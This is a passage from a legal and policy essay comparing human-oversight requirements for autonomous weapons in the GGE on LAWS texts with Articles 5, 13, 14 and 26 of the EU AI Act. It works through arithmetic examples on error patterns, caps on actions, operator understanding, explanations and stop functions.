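The manual could truthfully describe both programs as 95 per cent accurate. The chain then has a careful officer, instead of the program, assess the 10 applicants who trained abroad.

| | Random errors | Errors in a known group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all 100 applicants | 5 | 5 |
| Errors among the 10 who trained abroad | 0.5 on average | 5 |
| Errors among the other 90 | 4.5 on average | 0 |
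| Program's error rate after the exclusion | 5% | 0% |

Excluding the group makes the second program safe but does not improve the first. An officer would have to check all 100 applications to be sure of finding the first program's five mistakes. If the officer checks 10 chosen at random, there is a 58 per cent chance of finding none of the mistakes.

The second program is better only if somebody knows about the pattern. Until then it is worse for the applicants who trained abroad, since it misjudges half of them, while the first program spreads its mistakes over everyone. It may also break anti-discrimination law if the group coincides with an ethnic minority. The pattern must also be identifiable beforehand. If the program failed on the ten people who would have turned out to be the best managers, the chain could not exclude them, because nobody could tell in advance who they were.

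Real tests are also harder to interpret than the example, which assumes that the true error rates are known. A program that misjudges 3 per cent of ordinary applicants still has about a 6 per cent chance of judging 90 of them without a mistake. The software house would need far more than 100 test cases before it could tell the chain to trust the program with everyone else.

The Act partly obliges providers to look for such patterns. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", how the system performs on specific groups of people. A provider that has found the weakness therefore has to disclose it, but one that has measured only average accuracy may not know it has anything to disclose. Article 10 does require it to examine its data for possible biases, and an authority could object that it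 should have tested separately for foreign qualifications.

A statistical forecast is good enough for artillery because shells that miss still land near the target, and gunners can aim well away from houses. A captain using a missile defence system has no comparable safety margin. If the system misidentifies 5 objects in 100 and all five are helicopters, the captain can switch off the automatic mode when helicopters are nearby. If the errors are random, the captain knows the error rate but cannot tell whether the next airliner is at risk.

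Accuracy can substitute for predictability where errors are small, somebody can correct them afterwards, and only the total matters, as when a shop forecasts how many loaves it will sell. In hiring, the total matters to the chain, which can expect about 20 mistakes among 400 applicants and may accept them because the program saves hours of work. Knowing the total does not help the applicant whom the program wrongly rejects, or the officer who is supposed to find that applicant among the other rejections.

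The AI Act therefore mostly moved the predictability requirement to the provider, who must know how the machine behaves under Articles 9, 13 and 15. On this point the Act is now stricter than the weapons text, which in September 2026 lost its only explicit requirement that the machine be predictable. But the weapons text still restricts use when the user cannot predict the system's errors, so a navy that cannot tell which aircraft its system will mistake for missiles must leave it switched off near an air route. The Act has no equivalent restriction, and a supermarket chain may keep using a program without knowing which applicants it will misjudge, as long as its average performance is good enough.

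## Limits on the context of use

A commander who cannot predict which vehicles a weapon will mistake for tanks can still limit how often it could make that mistake. A weapon that can search only one empty valley for one hour, and attack at most twice, can do little accidental harm even if nobody is watching it.

### How the limits work

Imagine a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes 1 in every 100 civilian vehicles it meets for a tank. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

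E = d × A × t × p

Here d is the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters per square kilometre per hour, A the area, t the number of hours and p the error rate of 0.01. On quiet roads, where d might be 0.5, a one-hour search of 4 square kilometres gives 0.5 × 4 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 mistaken attacks. The same weapon searching 40 square kilometres for ten hours gives 2, a hundred times as many.

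A limit on the types of target lowers p if it excludes targets that resemble civilian objects. Few civilian objects look like a tank, but an army lorry may look like a grocer's lorry. A time limit also keeps the commander's knowledge current, since a road that is empty at six may be full of market-goers by eight.

All of this depends on estimates, and d may rise from 0.5 to 50 within minutes if refugees turn onto the road. A cap on the number of attacks still works then, because a weapon limited to two attacks can hit at most two wrong targets.

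### The arithmetic of a cap

If a machine gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong and may take 5 actions before a person has to make the next decision, the expected number of errors is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the chance of at least one error is about 5 per cent. With 500 actions, the expected number is 5, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent.

A cap on the number of actions per permission does not by itself reduce the total number of actions. If the cap is five, an operator who gives permission a hundred times has still let the machine act 500 times. The operator has a hundred chances to stop the machine, but how much they help depends on how the errors arise. The table compares random errors with a fault, such as a badly calibrated sensor, that makes every action wrong on 1 day in 100. Both cases assume the machine would take 500 actions a day if nobody stopped it.

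| Expected errors per day | Random errors | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| No human decision before the 500th action | 5 | 5 |
| A decision after every 5 actions, always to continue | 5 | 5 |
| A decision after every 5 actions, to stop if any was wrong | About 1 | 0.05 |

Caps help most against a common fault, because they limit the damage on the day it occurs to 5 errors instead of 500. But the last row applies only if the operator recognises an error as soon as it happens. An operator who cannot see the target area may not, and the second row applies to one who renews the permission out of habit.

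Someone also has to decide what the cap applies to. Ten launchers with a cap of five attacks each can carry out fifty. Sari's objection in EJIL: Talk! is relevant because, if nobody can say in advance which parts of a network make up one weapon, it is unclear whether the ten launchers together may carry out five attacks or fifty.

### What states kept and dropped in 2026

In its 2023 report, the GGE on LAWS recommended that states limit, where necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Its December 2025 text added the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously. The text treated all these limits as ways to ensure that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. Because it sets no numerical limits, a government confident in its predictions could argue that it needs only loose ones.

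The draft report of July 2026 still included the limits on scale. They probably remain in the final version, since Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not mention them among the cuts it criticises.

Before the July draft, states dropped one limit that restricted targets to those that are military by nature, and there is no sign that the group restored it as the ICRC wanted. A state could therefore set an autonomous weapon to attack lorries that an army has requisitioned, with the same risk as in the ICRC's example of the bus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, after the Review Conference in November, the ICRC again urged states to restrict the autonomous weapons they do not ban.

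Limits are useless if the weapon can change them. For example, a drone that finds no tanks in its assigned valley might extend its search to the next valley, where there is a village. The rule against this in the December text covered only significant changes to the mission parameters. The July version seems to have been stricter, since Human Rights Watch understood it to let only a human change the parameters at all.

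Some form of this rule seems to have lasted until the evening of the adoption. Hours earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". That is a natural reading, but it makes the rule only as strict as the authorisation. If a commander authorises attacks on any tank in a province for a month, the weapon will hardly ever need to change its parameters.

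A very narrow limit on targets may even take a weapon outside the group's definition of an autonomous weapon. In the same transcript, the chair distinguished a class of targets, from which the system picks what to attack, from a specific group that the people planning the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. This implies that a weapon sent against a formation chosen by the planners may not be an autonomous weapon, though one that picks its own targets from a class still is.

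### Intended purpose as a limit

Article 14 of the AI Act does not limit the duration, area or number of a system's actions or the people it may affect, nor does it forbid a system from changing such limits. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper came closer, since one of its examples of oversight was a driverless car that stops operating when visibility is too poor for its sensors. A provider may build this kind of limit into a system as an oversight measure, but Article 14 does not specifically require one.

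The closest general limit is the system's intended purpose. Under the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, even the provider's sales materials help determine that purpose. If the software house promises in its brochure that the ranking program can handle "ten applicants or ten million", it will struggle to argue later that the program was meant only for small batches.

The intended purpose usually limits the kind of use but not the amount. The instructions for use have to state how long the system should last and how often it needs maintenance, but the Act does not expressly require them to state how many cases one overseer can handle. Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to respect a limit, such as 500 applications a week per officer, only if the software house includes one in the instructions.

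The Act is stricter about tests on real people before a system goes on sale. A provider testing a high-risk system in real conditions needs a plan that describes the test's "geographical, population and temporal scope". Under Article 60, a market surveillance authority must approve the plan, though silence for 30 days can count as approval. The test may last up to six months, with a possible six-month extension if the provider notifies the authority and explains why it is needed. The software house would therefore need to set a time limit for testing its program on real applicants, although the Act doesn't require one for selling it.

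### Police searches for faces

The closest counterpart to the weapons limits is in Article 5, which generally prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. There are three exceptions:

- searches for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- the prevention of an imminent threat to life or of a terrorist attack;
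- searches for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even in these cases, the police may use the technology only if national law permits it, and only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which may agree only if the period, the area and the persons covered are limited to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

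Limits on time, place and persons reduce errors in the same way as limits on weapons. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 10,000 people an hour for six hours to find one abducted girl, and the software wrongly reports a match in one of every million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is 60,000 × 1 × 0.000001 = 0.06. If the police instead compare every passer-by with a list of 1,000 people, the expected number is 60. The limits therefore determine how many false matches there are for two people to check separately under Article 14.

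Article 5 is stricter than the weapons text in one respect, because someone outside the police has to approve the limits. Its most likely model is the warrant for a telephone tap, which also specifies a person and a period, so its resemblance to the weapons text is weak evidence that one was based on the other.

Article 26(10) sets looser rules for later searches of recordings, for example when detectives compare a robber's photograph with a week of footage from a shopping street. To search for a suspect or a convicted person, the police must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and untargeted searches are banned. The article does not mention area or duration separately,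 but it requires the police to document every use and report annually, so the supervising authorities can at least see whether use is increasing.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to state in advance the period and frequency of a system's intended use, as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment. If either changes, the deployer must update the assessment, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to continue using the system.

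| Rule | Who sets the limit | Is it numerical? | Must anyone approve a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons text | The state and its commanders | It can be, but the text gives no figures | Yes, a human, who may be the same commander |
| Intended purpose and instructions | The provider | Only if the provider chooses | Not for a higher volume within the purpose |
| Article 5, live police searches | A court or independent authority, at the request of the police | The period is, case by case | Yes, someone outside the police |
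| Article 26(10), later police searches | The law, and an authority in most cases | No | A new search usually needs authorisation |
| Article 27, impact assessment | The deployer | Partly, as a description | No |

### A hundred times as many applications

Suppose the supermarket chain, which has used its program on 400 applications at a time, starts recruiting centrally for all its stores and lets people apply with one click. It now receives 40,000 applications. At the earlier example's error rate of 5 per cent, the program misjudges 2,000 applicants instead of 20.

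Little in the Act applies to this increase. It isn't a substantial modification, because the system itself hasn't changed, and the program's intended purpose is still to rank applicants for jobs in shops. Article 27 doesn't apply to the chain. If a city council used the same program and its applications rose as sharply, it would have to update its assessment, but it could keep using the program in the meantime.

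The manual's instruction to reread every tenth rejected application does require more rereading as the volume grows. The program now rejects 36,000 people, so the officers have to reread 3,600 applications, which takes 300 hours at five minutes each. If the chain still allows only the three hours that were enough for the original batch, they have three seconds per application. An authority could object that nobody can effectively oversee the program under these conditions and that the software house should have foreseen them, particularly if its brochure promised that the program could handle ten million applicants. The objection is sound, but someone would have to investigate before raising it, probably long after the rejections.

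Defenders of the Act can reply that civilian systems are too varied for a general cap. An insulin pump that waited for a nurse after every fifth adjustment would endanger the patient, while 500 unreviewed asylum decisions would be far too many. A cap of 5 applications would require 8,000 human decisions for the chain's 40,000 applicants, and the officers would soon approve them without looking. Many civilian errors can also be reversed, at least in principle, so people have more time to correct them than they would after a missile strike.

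This is a good argument against writing one number into the law. But weapons vary too, so the weapons text asks states to set limits for each operation. The AI Act could similarly require the provider of each system to state the highest volume at which it has tested human oversight. An insulin pump might have no cap on its adjustments but a limit on the number of patients per nurse.

High volume defeats only some kinds of human review. Officers can estimate how often the program is wrong from a large enough sample, and carefully rereading 360 applications gives nearly the same precision whether the program has rejected 3,600 people or 36,000. Review fails at high volume when it is meant to find the individual people the program has wronged, because any unread rejection may be one of those cases.

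High volume also lets a single fault affect many applications before anyone checks the decisions. The chain could prevent this by processing the applications in batches of 400 and having an officer reread 36 of the 360 rejections before the next batch starts. If the program misreads a new kind of diploma and 10 per cent of the rejections are wrong as a result, the sample has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the officer recognises the fault, they can stop the program before it reaches the other 39,600 applicants.

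## The operator's understanding of the system

A personnel officer who rereads rejected applications will notice a misread diploma only if they can see the diploma and know that the program has trouble with new kinds. They don't need to know how the program turns a CV into a score. Someone who oversees a machine can understand three different things about it:

- **How it works inside:** the data, rules and weights that turn an input into an output.
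- **What it can and cannot do:** the tasks it performs well, the conditions in which it fails, and how often. This is functional understanding.
- **What is happening now:** the state of the machine and of whatever it is acting on. This is situational awareness.

A person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer who programmed a ship's missile defence knows how it classifies objects but, working ashore, does not know what is approaching the ship today. A new officer may read the screen correctly without knowing that the computer sometimes labels descending airliners as missiles. Situational awareness can also be partial. The officer may know that the system is in automatic mode and has two missiles left, but not what the approaching object is.

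### What the weapons texts require

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS concentrates on functional understanding. Its measures on testing and training are meant to make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations "in their expected use". Tests show engineers and buyers where the weapon fails, and training passes that knowledge on to commanders and operators. The text does not require operators to understand the software. *Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar demand. It welcomes the measures on interfaces, guidance and training because they contribute to users' "functional understanding", which it calls a key component of meaningful human control.

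An operator's functional understanding of a system is limited by the quality of the tests it is based on, and in September 2026 delegates disagreed about how realistic those tests must be. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico wanted them to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom thought a state could do without simulations if it could establish the expected performance another way. That is reasonable for a missile defence system with decades of service, but a new system has no service record from which to establish its performance.

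Explainability, which the group dropped from its final report, has more to do with how a weapon works internally, but even its supporters tied the requirement to the decisions people make. The British delegate wanted a weapon's behaviour and outputs to be "explainable to those making decisions over the development and use" of it. Australia's delegate said the system had to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. By that standard, a commander needs a much simpler explanation than an engineer does. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the final report does not require anyone to share source code or training data. A navy that buys a weapon abroad may therefore have to rely on tests because it cannot inspect either.

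Knowledge of the target and its surroundings is mainly a matter for IHL. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law and singling out the individual target. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected for attack. So someone, or the planning and the weapon together, must establish that this particular object is a tank, not just that the weapon usually recognises tanks. The American directive on autonomous weapons covers the other half of situational awareness, knowledge of the system itself, by requiring "transparent feedback on system status".

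The final report of September 2026 seems to require less understanding than the December text. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described to states a requirement that covers a weapon's use and anticipated effects but not its capabilities and limitations. Peru had wanted a guarantee that people would *fully* understand those capabilities and limitations.

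### From "fully" to "properly"

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act also used the word "fully", but Article 14(4)(a), as it appears on the European Commission's current page, requires only that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a system.

In both versions, overseers have to understand what the system can and cannot do, not how it works inside. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), which interprets the proposal for engineers and managers, supports this reading, since its first technical measure is that engineers can accurately describe what the system can and cannot do. By using the word "fully", the proposal therefore required overseers to understand everything the system can and cannot do, which is impossible because testers can try only a finite number of cases.

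The new wording changes how well the overseer must understand the system ("properly") and how much they must understand about it ("relevant"). A loan officer who oversees a credit-scoring tool needs to know that it is unreliable for people with short credit histories, but not which programming language its developers used. A sensible test is whether knowing about a limitation could change what the overseer does with an output. By that test, a provider could not leave out a weakness just because it is embarrassing or affects few people.

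Point (a) also covers part of situational awareness, because the overseer must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance. Under point (c), the overseer must be able to "correctly interpret" the system's output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. If the credit tool shows a score of 620, the officer has to know whether that is a probability, a rank or a number of points, and how much worse it is than 640.

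### The instructions for use

Article 13 covers much of the information that overseers need. It sets a general requirement of transparency and requires the instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. Besides the figures on accuracy, the instructions must describe any technical means of explaining the output "where applicable", and the measures that help deployers interpret it. When appropriate, they must also specify the input data or include relevant information about the training and testing data.

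The words "where applicable" limit what this item in the list requires for opaque systems. If a credit tool can list the factors that lowered a score, the manual must describe that function, but the item does not create a duty to build the function if the tool lacks it. To require one, an authority would have to rely on the general requirement of transparency and argue that nobody can interpret the score without reasons.

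Article 13 is addressed to the deployer, so a bank could file the manual in its legal department and never show it to the loan officer. Article 14 partly fills this gap because it refers to the people who carry out oversight. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists a draft standard from the European standards bodies that covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. It was still in development in December 2025.

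### A loan officer with a good manual

Suppose a bank's tool refuses 100 loan applicants, 10 of whom would have repaid. Twenty of the 100 have short credit histories, including 8 of the 10 who would have repaid. A loan officer may overturn refusals. The table shows how many of the 10 mistaken refusals the officer would correct, depending on what the officer knows. In the last row, the officer obtains the rent records of the 20 people with short histories and finds that 7 always paid on time. These 7 include 6 of the 8 who would have repaid the loan and 1 of the 12 who would not.

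| What the officer knows | Refusals overturned | Mistakes corrected | Bad loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool's overall error rate | 20 chosen at random | 2 on average | 18 on average |
| That the tool is weak on short credit histories | The 20 with short histories | 8 | 12 |
| The same, plus those 20 people's rent records | The 7 who always paid on time | 6 | 1 |

An officer with functional understanding knows which group to look at, but needs information about the individual people in it to know which of them the tool has misjudged. The officer in the second row has everything that Article 14(4)(a) mentions and would still grant 12 bad loans to correct 8 mistakes. No bank would allow that, so in practice the officer would probably leave the refusals as they are.

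Displaying more of the tool's own data may not help. Suppose the tool has missed an applicant's second job and recorded an income of €1,200 a month instead of €2,000. The screen shows a low income and a low score, and gives the income as the reason for the score. This is all consistent, so only a payslip would reveal the mistake. General knowledge can sometimes help an officer judge a score. If the tool marks someone down for losing a job, the officer may know that the local factory has closed and that the applicant was not to blame. But the officer knows this by luck, and an officer who works in another city would not know it.

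### Does the Act require information about the case?

Article 14 does not expressly require an overseer to have any information about the applicant beyond what the tool displays. Points (a) and (c) are about the system and its output. Article 26(4) requires a deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it does not address what the overseer can check the tool against. The closest the Act comes to requiring such information is its rule that two people must verify a biometric match, which applies to only one kind of use.

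One can still derive such a requirement from the word "effectively". Human oversight must aim to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and the main such risk with a credit tool is that it wrongly refuses particular people. An officer who can't recognise a wrong refusal can't reduce that risk, however well they understand the tool. Point (d), on overriding an output in a particular situation, also presupposes that the overseer can have a reason to do so.

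The argument has limits, because Article 14 binds the provider, and a software company can't supply an applicant's payslips. Oversight can also work at the level of the whole system. An officer who notices that refusals have doubled since Monday can suspend the tool without knowing anything about any applicant. The more defensible reading is therefore that the provider must not build a system that prevents independent checks. A credit tool should let the officer open the original documents and correct an entry, and the instructions should cover when to do this. The AI Act mostly leaves it to the bank, as deployer, to decide whether to collect those documents.

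Other laws may address it. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income and expenses, and to verify it where necessary. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their point of view and ask for a review. The applicant with two jobs could then send in the missing payslip. But applicants must first know that something is wrong, and the directive does not help people rejected by a hiring program.

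### Do explanations help people find errors?

Developers often offer explanations as a remedy, assuming that people who see why a system produced an output will notice when the reasons are bad. The experimental evidence mostly does not support this assumption.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a transparent model with few factors were better at predicting its estimates. But participants with a transparent model were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

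Langer and colleagues point out that it is hard to turn a psychological requirement, such as that overseers understand a system's limitations, into something an auditor can measure. Asking overseers what the system will do in various cases may not be enough, because people in the experiment with flats could do well on such a quiz and still do badly at the task that oversight is for. This is a further reason to test by experiment whether overseers find errors.

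Professional knowledge does not solve the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the difference between the two results could easily be chance. The clinicians also had the patient's history, examination findings and X-ray, so access to independent information does not guarantee that people will resist a model's errors.

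A language model's explanation is often fluent text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

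Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also showed its route, because following a marked route takes less effort than solving the maze. People can see that a route is wrong if it runs through a wall, but they can't check a credit score this way from a list of the factors behind it. "Short credit history" may accurately describe the tool's reasoning and still be a bad reason to refuse a particular applicant.

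Apart from the clinicians, the participants in these experiments were laypeople doing short online tasks. A loan officer who uses the same tool for a year may learn to read its explanations better than they did. Even so, a provider can't assume that adding an explanation satisfies point (c). An explanation that links each factor to its source, such as the payslip behind the income figure, is more likely to help because the officer can check it.

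### Can people control a machine they can't see into?

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can control a system without understanding how it works. He imagines an office thermostat that uses machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. He can't follow how it does this. One day he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, although he is expecting a colleague whom the cold could make ill. Wood argues that he still controls the thermostat and that the failure is his own, because he knew what it would do, set it, and forgot about his colleague.

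Wood's thermostat shows that a person can control a system without knowing how it works inside. But Wood can easily understand what the thermostat does, because it does one thing and he can feel the result. The objection to opaque systems is that people may believe they know what a system does when they have only seen it succeed under test conditions.

A medical case supports the objection. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model with readable rules had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home instead. A neural network trained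 on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not see what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

Further testing on the same records would not have exposed the fault, since the pattern held in them. The researchers did lack functional understanding, as they didn't know how the model would perform on asthmatics who received no special care. But they knew to ask about asthmatics only because they could read the rules. With an opaque model, people might not think to ask until patients have died.

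So functional understanding is enough for control if the tests resemble actual use and people discover mistakes soon after they happen. A thermostat meets both conditions, and a missile defence on the open sea may come close. A credit tool meets the second only in part, because the bank learns which borrowers default but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. Its wrong refusals stay hidden, as the benefit of intensive care did in the hospital records, so someone has to look inside the tool to find the bad rule.

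That person need not be the loan officer. The experiment with flats suggests that the officer might even do worse if shown the model's calculations. Engineers and auditors have the time and training to examine a model before it is sold. The officer needs to know which kinds of cases they found the model weak on, and needs documents to check those cases against. For credit scoring, a provider can often choose a model simple enough for its own staff to understand. Article 14 does not require this, and a provider that sells an opaque tool can tell buyers only about the limitations that its tests have revealed.

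## The ability to intervene, override and halt

A loan officer who recognises a wrong refusal still needs a way to undo it, just as an officer on a ship who recognises an airliner on the screen needs a way to hold fire. "Stopping the machine" can mean four different powers:

| Power | Ship's missile defence | Bank's credit tool | Where the AI Act covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to use the system | The captain leaves the automatic mode off near an air route | The loan officer assesses an unusual applicant by hand | Article 14(4)(d) |
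| Disregarding or reversing one output | The officer on watch marks one track as an airliner | The loan officer grants a loan that the tool refused | Article 14(4)(d) |
| Interrupting operation | The officer switches the system to manual | The bank stops sending applications through the tool | Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) |
| Deactivating for good | The navy removes the system from the ship | The software company withdraws the tool | Articles 20 and 79 |

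### Who may stop a system, and who must

Article 14(4)(d), in the European Commission's current edition, requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The Act does not define these verbs. In their ordinary sense, a loan officer disregards an AI system's refusal by giving it no weight, overrides it by granting the loan before the refusal goes out, and reverses it by granting the loan afterwards. Reversal may come too late to help. If a bank grants a mortgage a month late, the flat the applicant wanted to buy may already have been sold.

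Article 14(4)(e) concerns the system's operation, which overseers must be able to influence or interrupt. Neither point obliges anyone to use these powers.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. "Risk" here has its meaning from EU product law, which is potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's intended purpose. One wrong refusal would hardly meet that test, but the bank might have to suspend a tool that refuses nearly everyone who has recently arrived from another country. Article 26(5) does not set a length for the suspension or a condition for ending it.

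The Act gives providers and authorities, not overseers, the power to end a system's use permanently. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that finds a breach must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.

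A much smaller event triggers the duty to stop under IHL than under the AI Act. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive, so recognising a single airliner on the screen is enough. The bank's duty to suspend under Article 26(5) of the AI Act depends on a judgement about the tool in general. It does not oblige the bank to correct one known mistake, although credit or discrimination law may.

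### Deactivating a weapon

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS calls for timely deactivation "and/or" for mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Under this wording, a state can choose one of these mechanisms and leave out human intervention.

The names of these mechanisms probably come from the rules on landmines. A 1996 protocol to the same convention defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component the mine needs, such as a battery. It also allows at most 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. These rules protect people who cross the field a year later, but not anyone who approaches a mine on its first day. A self-destruct timer on a drone has the same weakness.

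The measure was still in the July 2026 draft and is probably in the final, non-binding report, since Human Rights Watch does not mention it among the cuts. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility in the text, including on how people exercise judgement.

The American directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. It therefore has to do this even if no person has noticed that something is wrong.

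Having a weapon request human help when it reaches its limits works well for limits that a machine can measure, such as an hour or a distance from the launcher, but badly for errors the machine cannot detect. A weapon that mistakes a lorry for a tank will not request help, because its system still registers it as within its limits.

### Munitions that nobody can recall

Several armies have artillery shells that release submunitions over an area where the gunners expect armoured vehicles. Each submunition scans the ground as it falls, fires if it detects a vehicle and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can recall it, but a commander can still control its use if limits set in advance keep the commander's judgement valid until the submunition has fired or destroyed itself.

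Suppose the shell flies for 40 seconds and the submunition then searches for 20 seconds, within 100 metres of the aiming point. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour travels 1 kilometre in that minute. If live pictures at the moment of firing show three tanks and no civilian vehicle within 1.1 kilometres of the aiming point, no lorry at that speed can reach the search area before the search ends. If the submunition could search for an hour, the commander would have to account for every lorry within about 60 kilometres.

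The argument assumes that the pictures are accurate. If a family is hiding in a barn beside the tanks, the commander's judgement was wrong from the start, but a recall button would not have helped, since nobody knew about the family. A recall button would help if a tank crew climbed out with their hands up after the weapon was fired. An ordinary shell cannot be recalled either, and armies accept this because its flight is short.

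In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye reads the final report as not requiring constant, direct control. That is sensible for the shell, but the same reading would cover a drone that searches for targets for a day, by which time the commander's pictures are too old to be useful. The longer a weapon can act, the stronger the case for requiring that someone can stop it.

### Coming to a halt in a safe state

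The Commission's 2021 proposal required only a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Parliament's 2023 position added that the procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". Lawmakers kept this wording but dropped Parliament's exception for cases in which human interference increases the risk.

In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a machine endangers nobody, which does not always mean that it is switched off. A scrapyard crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load if it loses power, so it has to lower the load before switching off. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Parliament's amendment combined the same two ideas, so machinery law is a likely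 source, especially as the Act's rules on risk management follow the same directive. But safety engineers in many industries use the term "safe state", so the drafters could have met it elsewhere.

Stopping an AI system can itself be dangerous. In an intensive care unit, an AI system might adjust a ventilator's pressure and oxygen for a sedated patient. A nurse sees the pressure rising for no good reason and presses stop. If the ventilator shuts down, the patient may suffer brain damage within minutes. In a safer design, the button switches off only the AI system, and the ventilator sounds an alarm and returns to settings that a doctor has approved. Those settings may suit the patient for a few minutes but not all night, so the instructions must specify how soon someone has to take over.

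Under Parliament's waiver, the manufacturer might have argued that it needed no stop function, because interrupting the treatment increased the risk. The final wording makes this much harder to argue, since the manufacturer has to find a state in which the patient keeps breathing. The weapons text doesn't mention a safe state, although weapons need one just as much, because a drone that switches off its motors above a town will fall on the town with its warhead.

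### Machinery leaves the clause behind

Article 14 has since stopped applying directly to machinery because of the Digital Omnibus. Cooper, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *EU AI Act Update*, explain that manufacturers would otherwise have had to comply with both the AI Act's high-risk duties and machinery law. Machinery law now takes precedence, and the Commission still has to add the AI requirements to it.

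A factory robot will still need an emergency stop, because machinery law requires one whether or not the robot uses AI. Article 14(4)(d) would also have let a worker overrule the robot's rejection of a part without stopping the production line, and Article 26(5) would have required the factory to suspend a robot that presented a risk. Neither now applies directly, and it is less certain what will replace them. The Commission could write similar rules for machinery, and the employer's general duties under workplace safety law continue in the meantime.

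The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to Cooper and colleagues, AI that serves only to assist users, improve performance or add convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure could endanger health or safety. A program that predicts which floor the next lift call will come from would probably fall outside the definition, so Article 14 would not require a way to stop it. A program that decides when the lift doors may close would still be a safety component.

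The stop clause therefore no longer applies directly to the machines it was most likely modelled on. It still covers medical devices and lifts, subject to any limits the Commission sets, and software for hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III. For a hiring program, a safe state might mean that no more rejections go out and every application stays open until a person has looked at it.

### A budget of seconds

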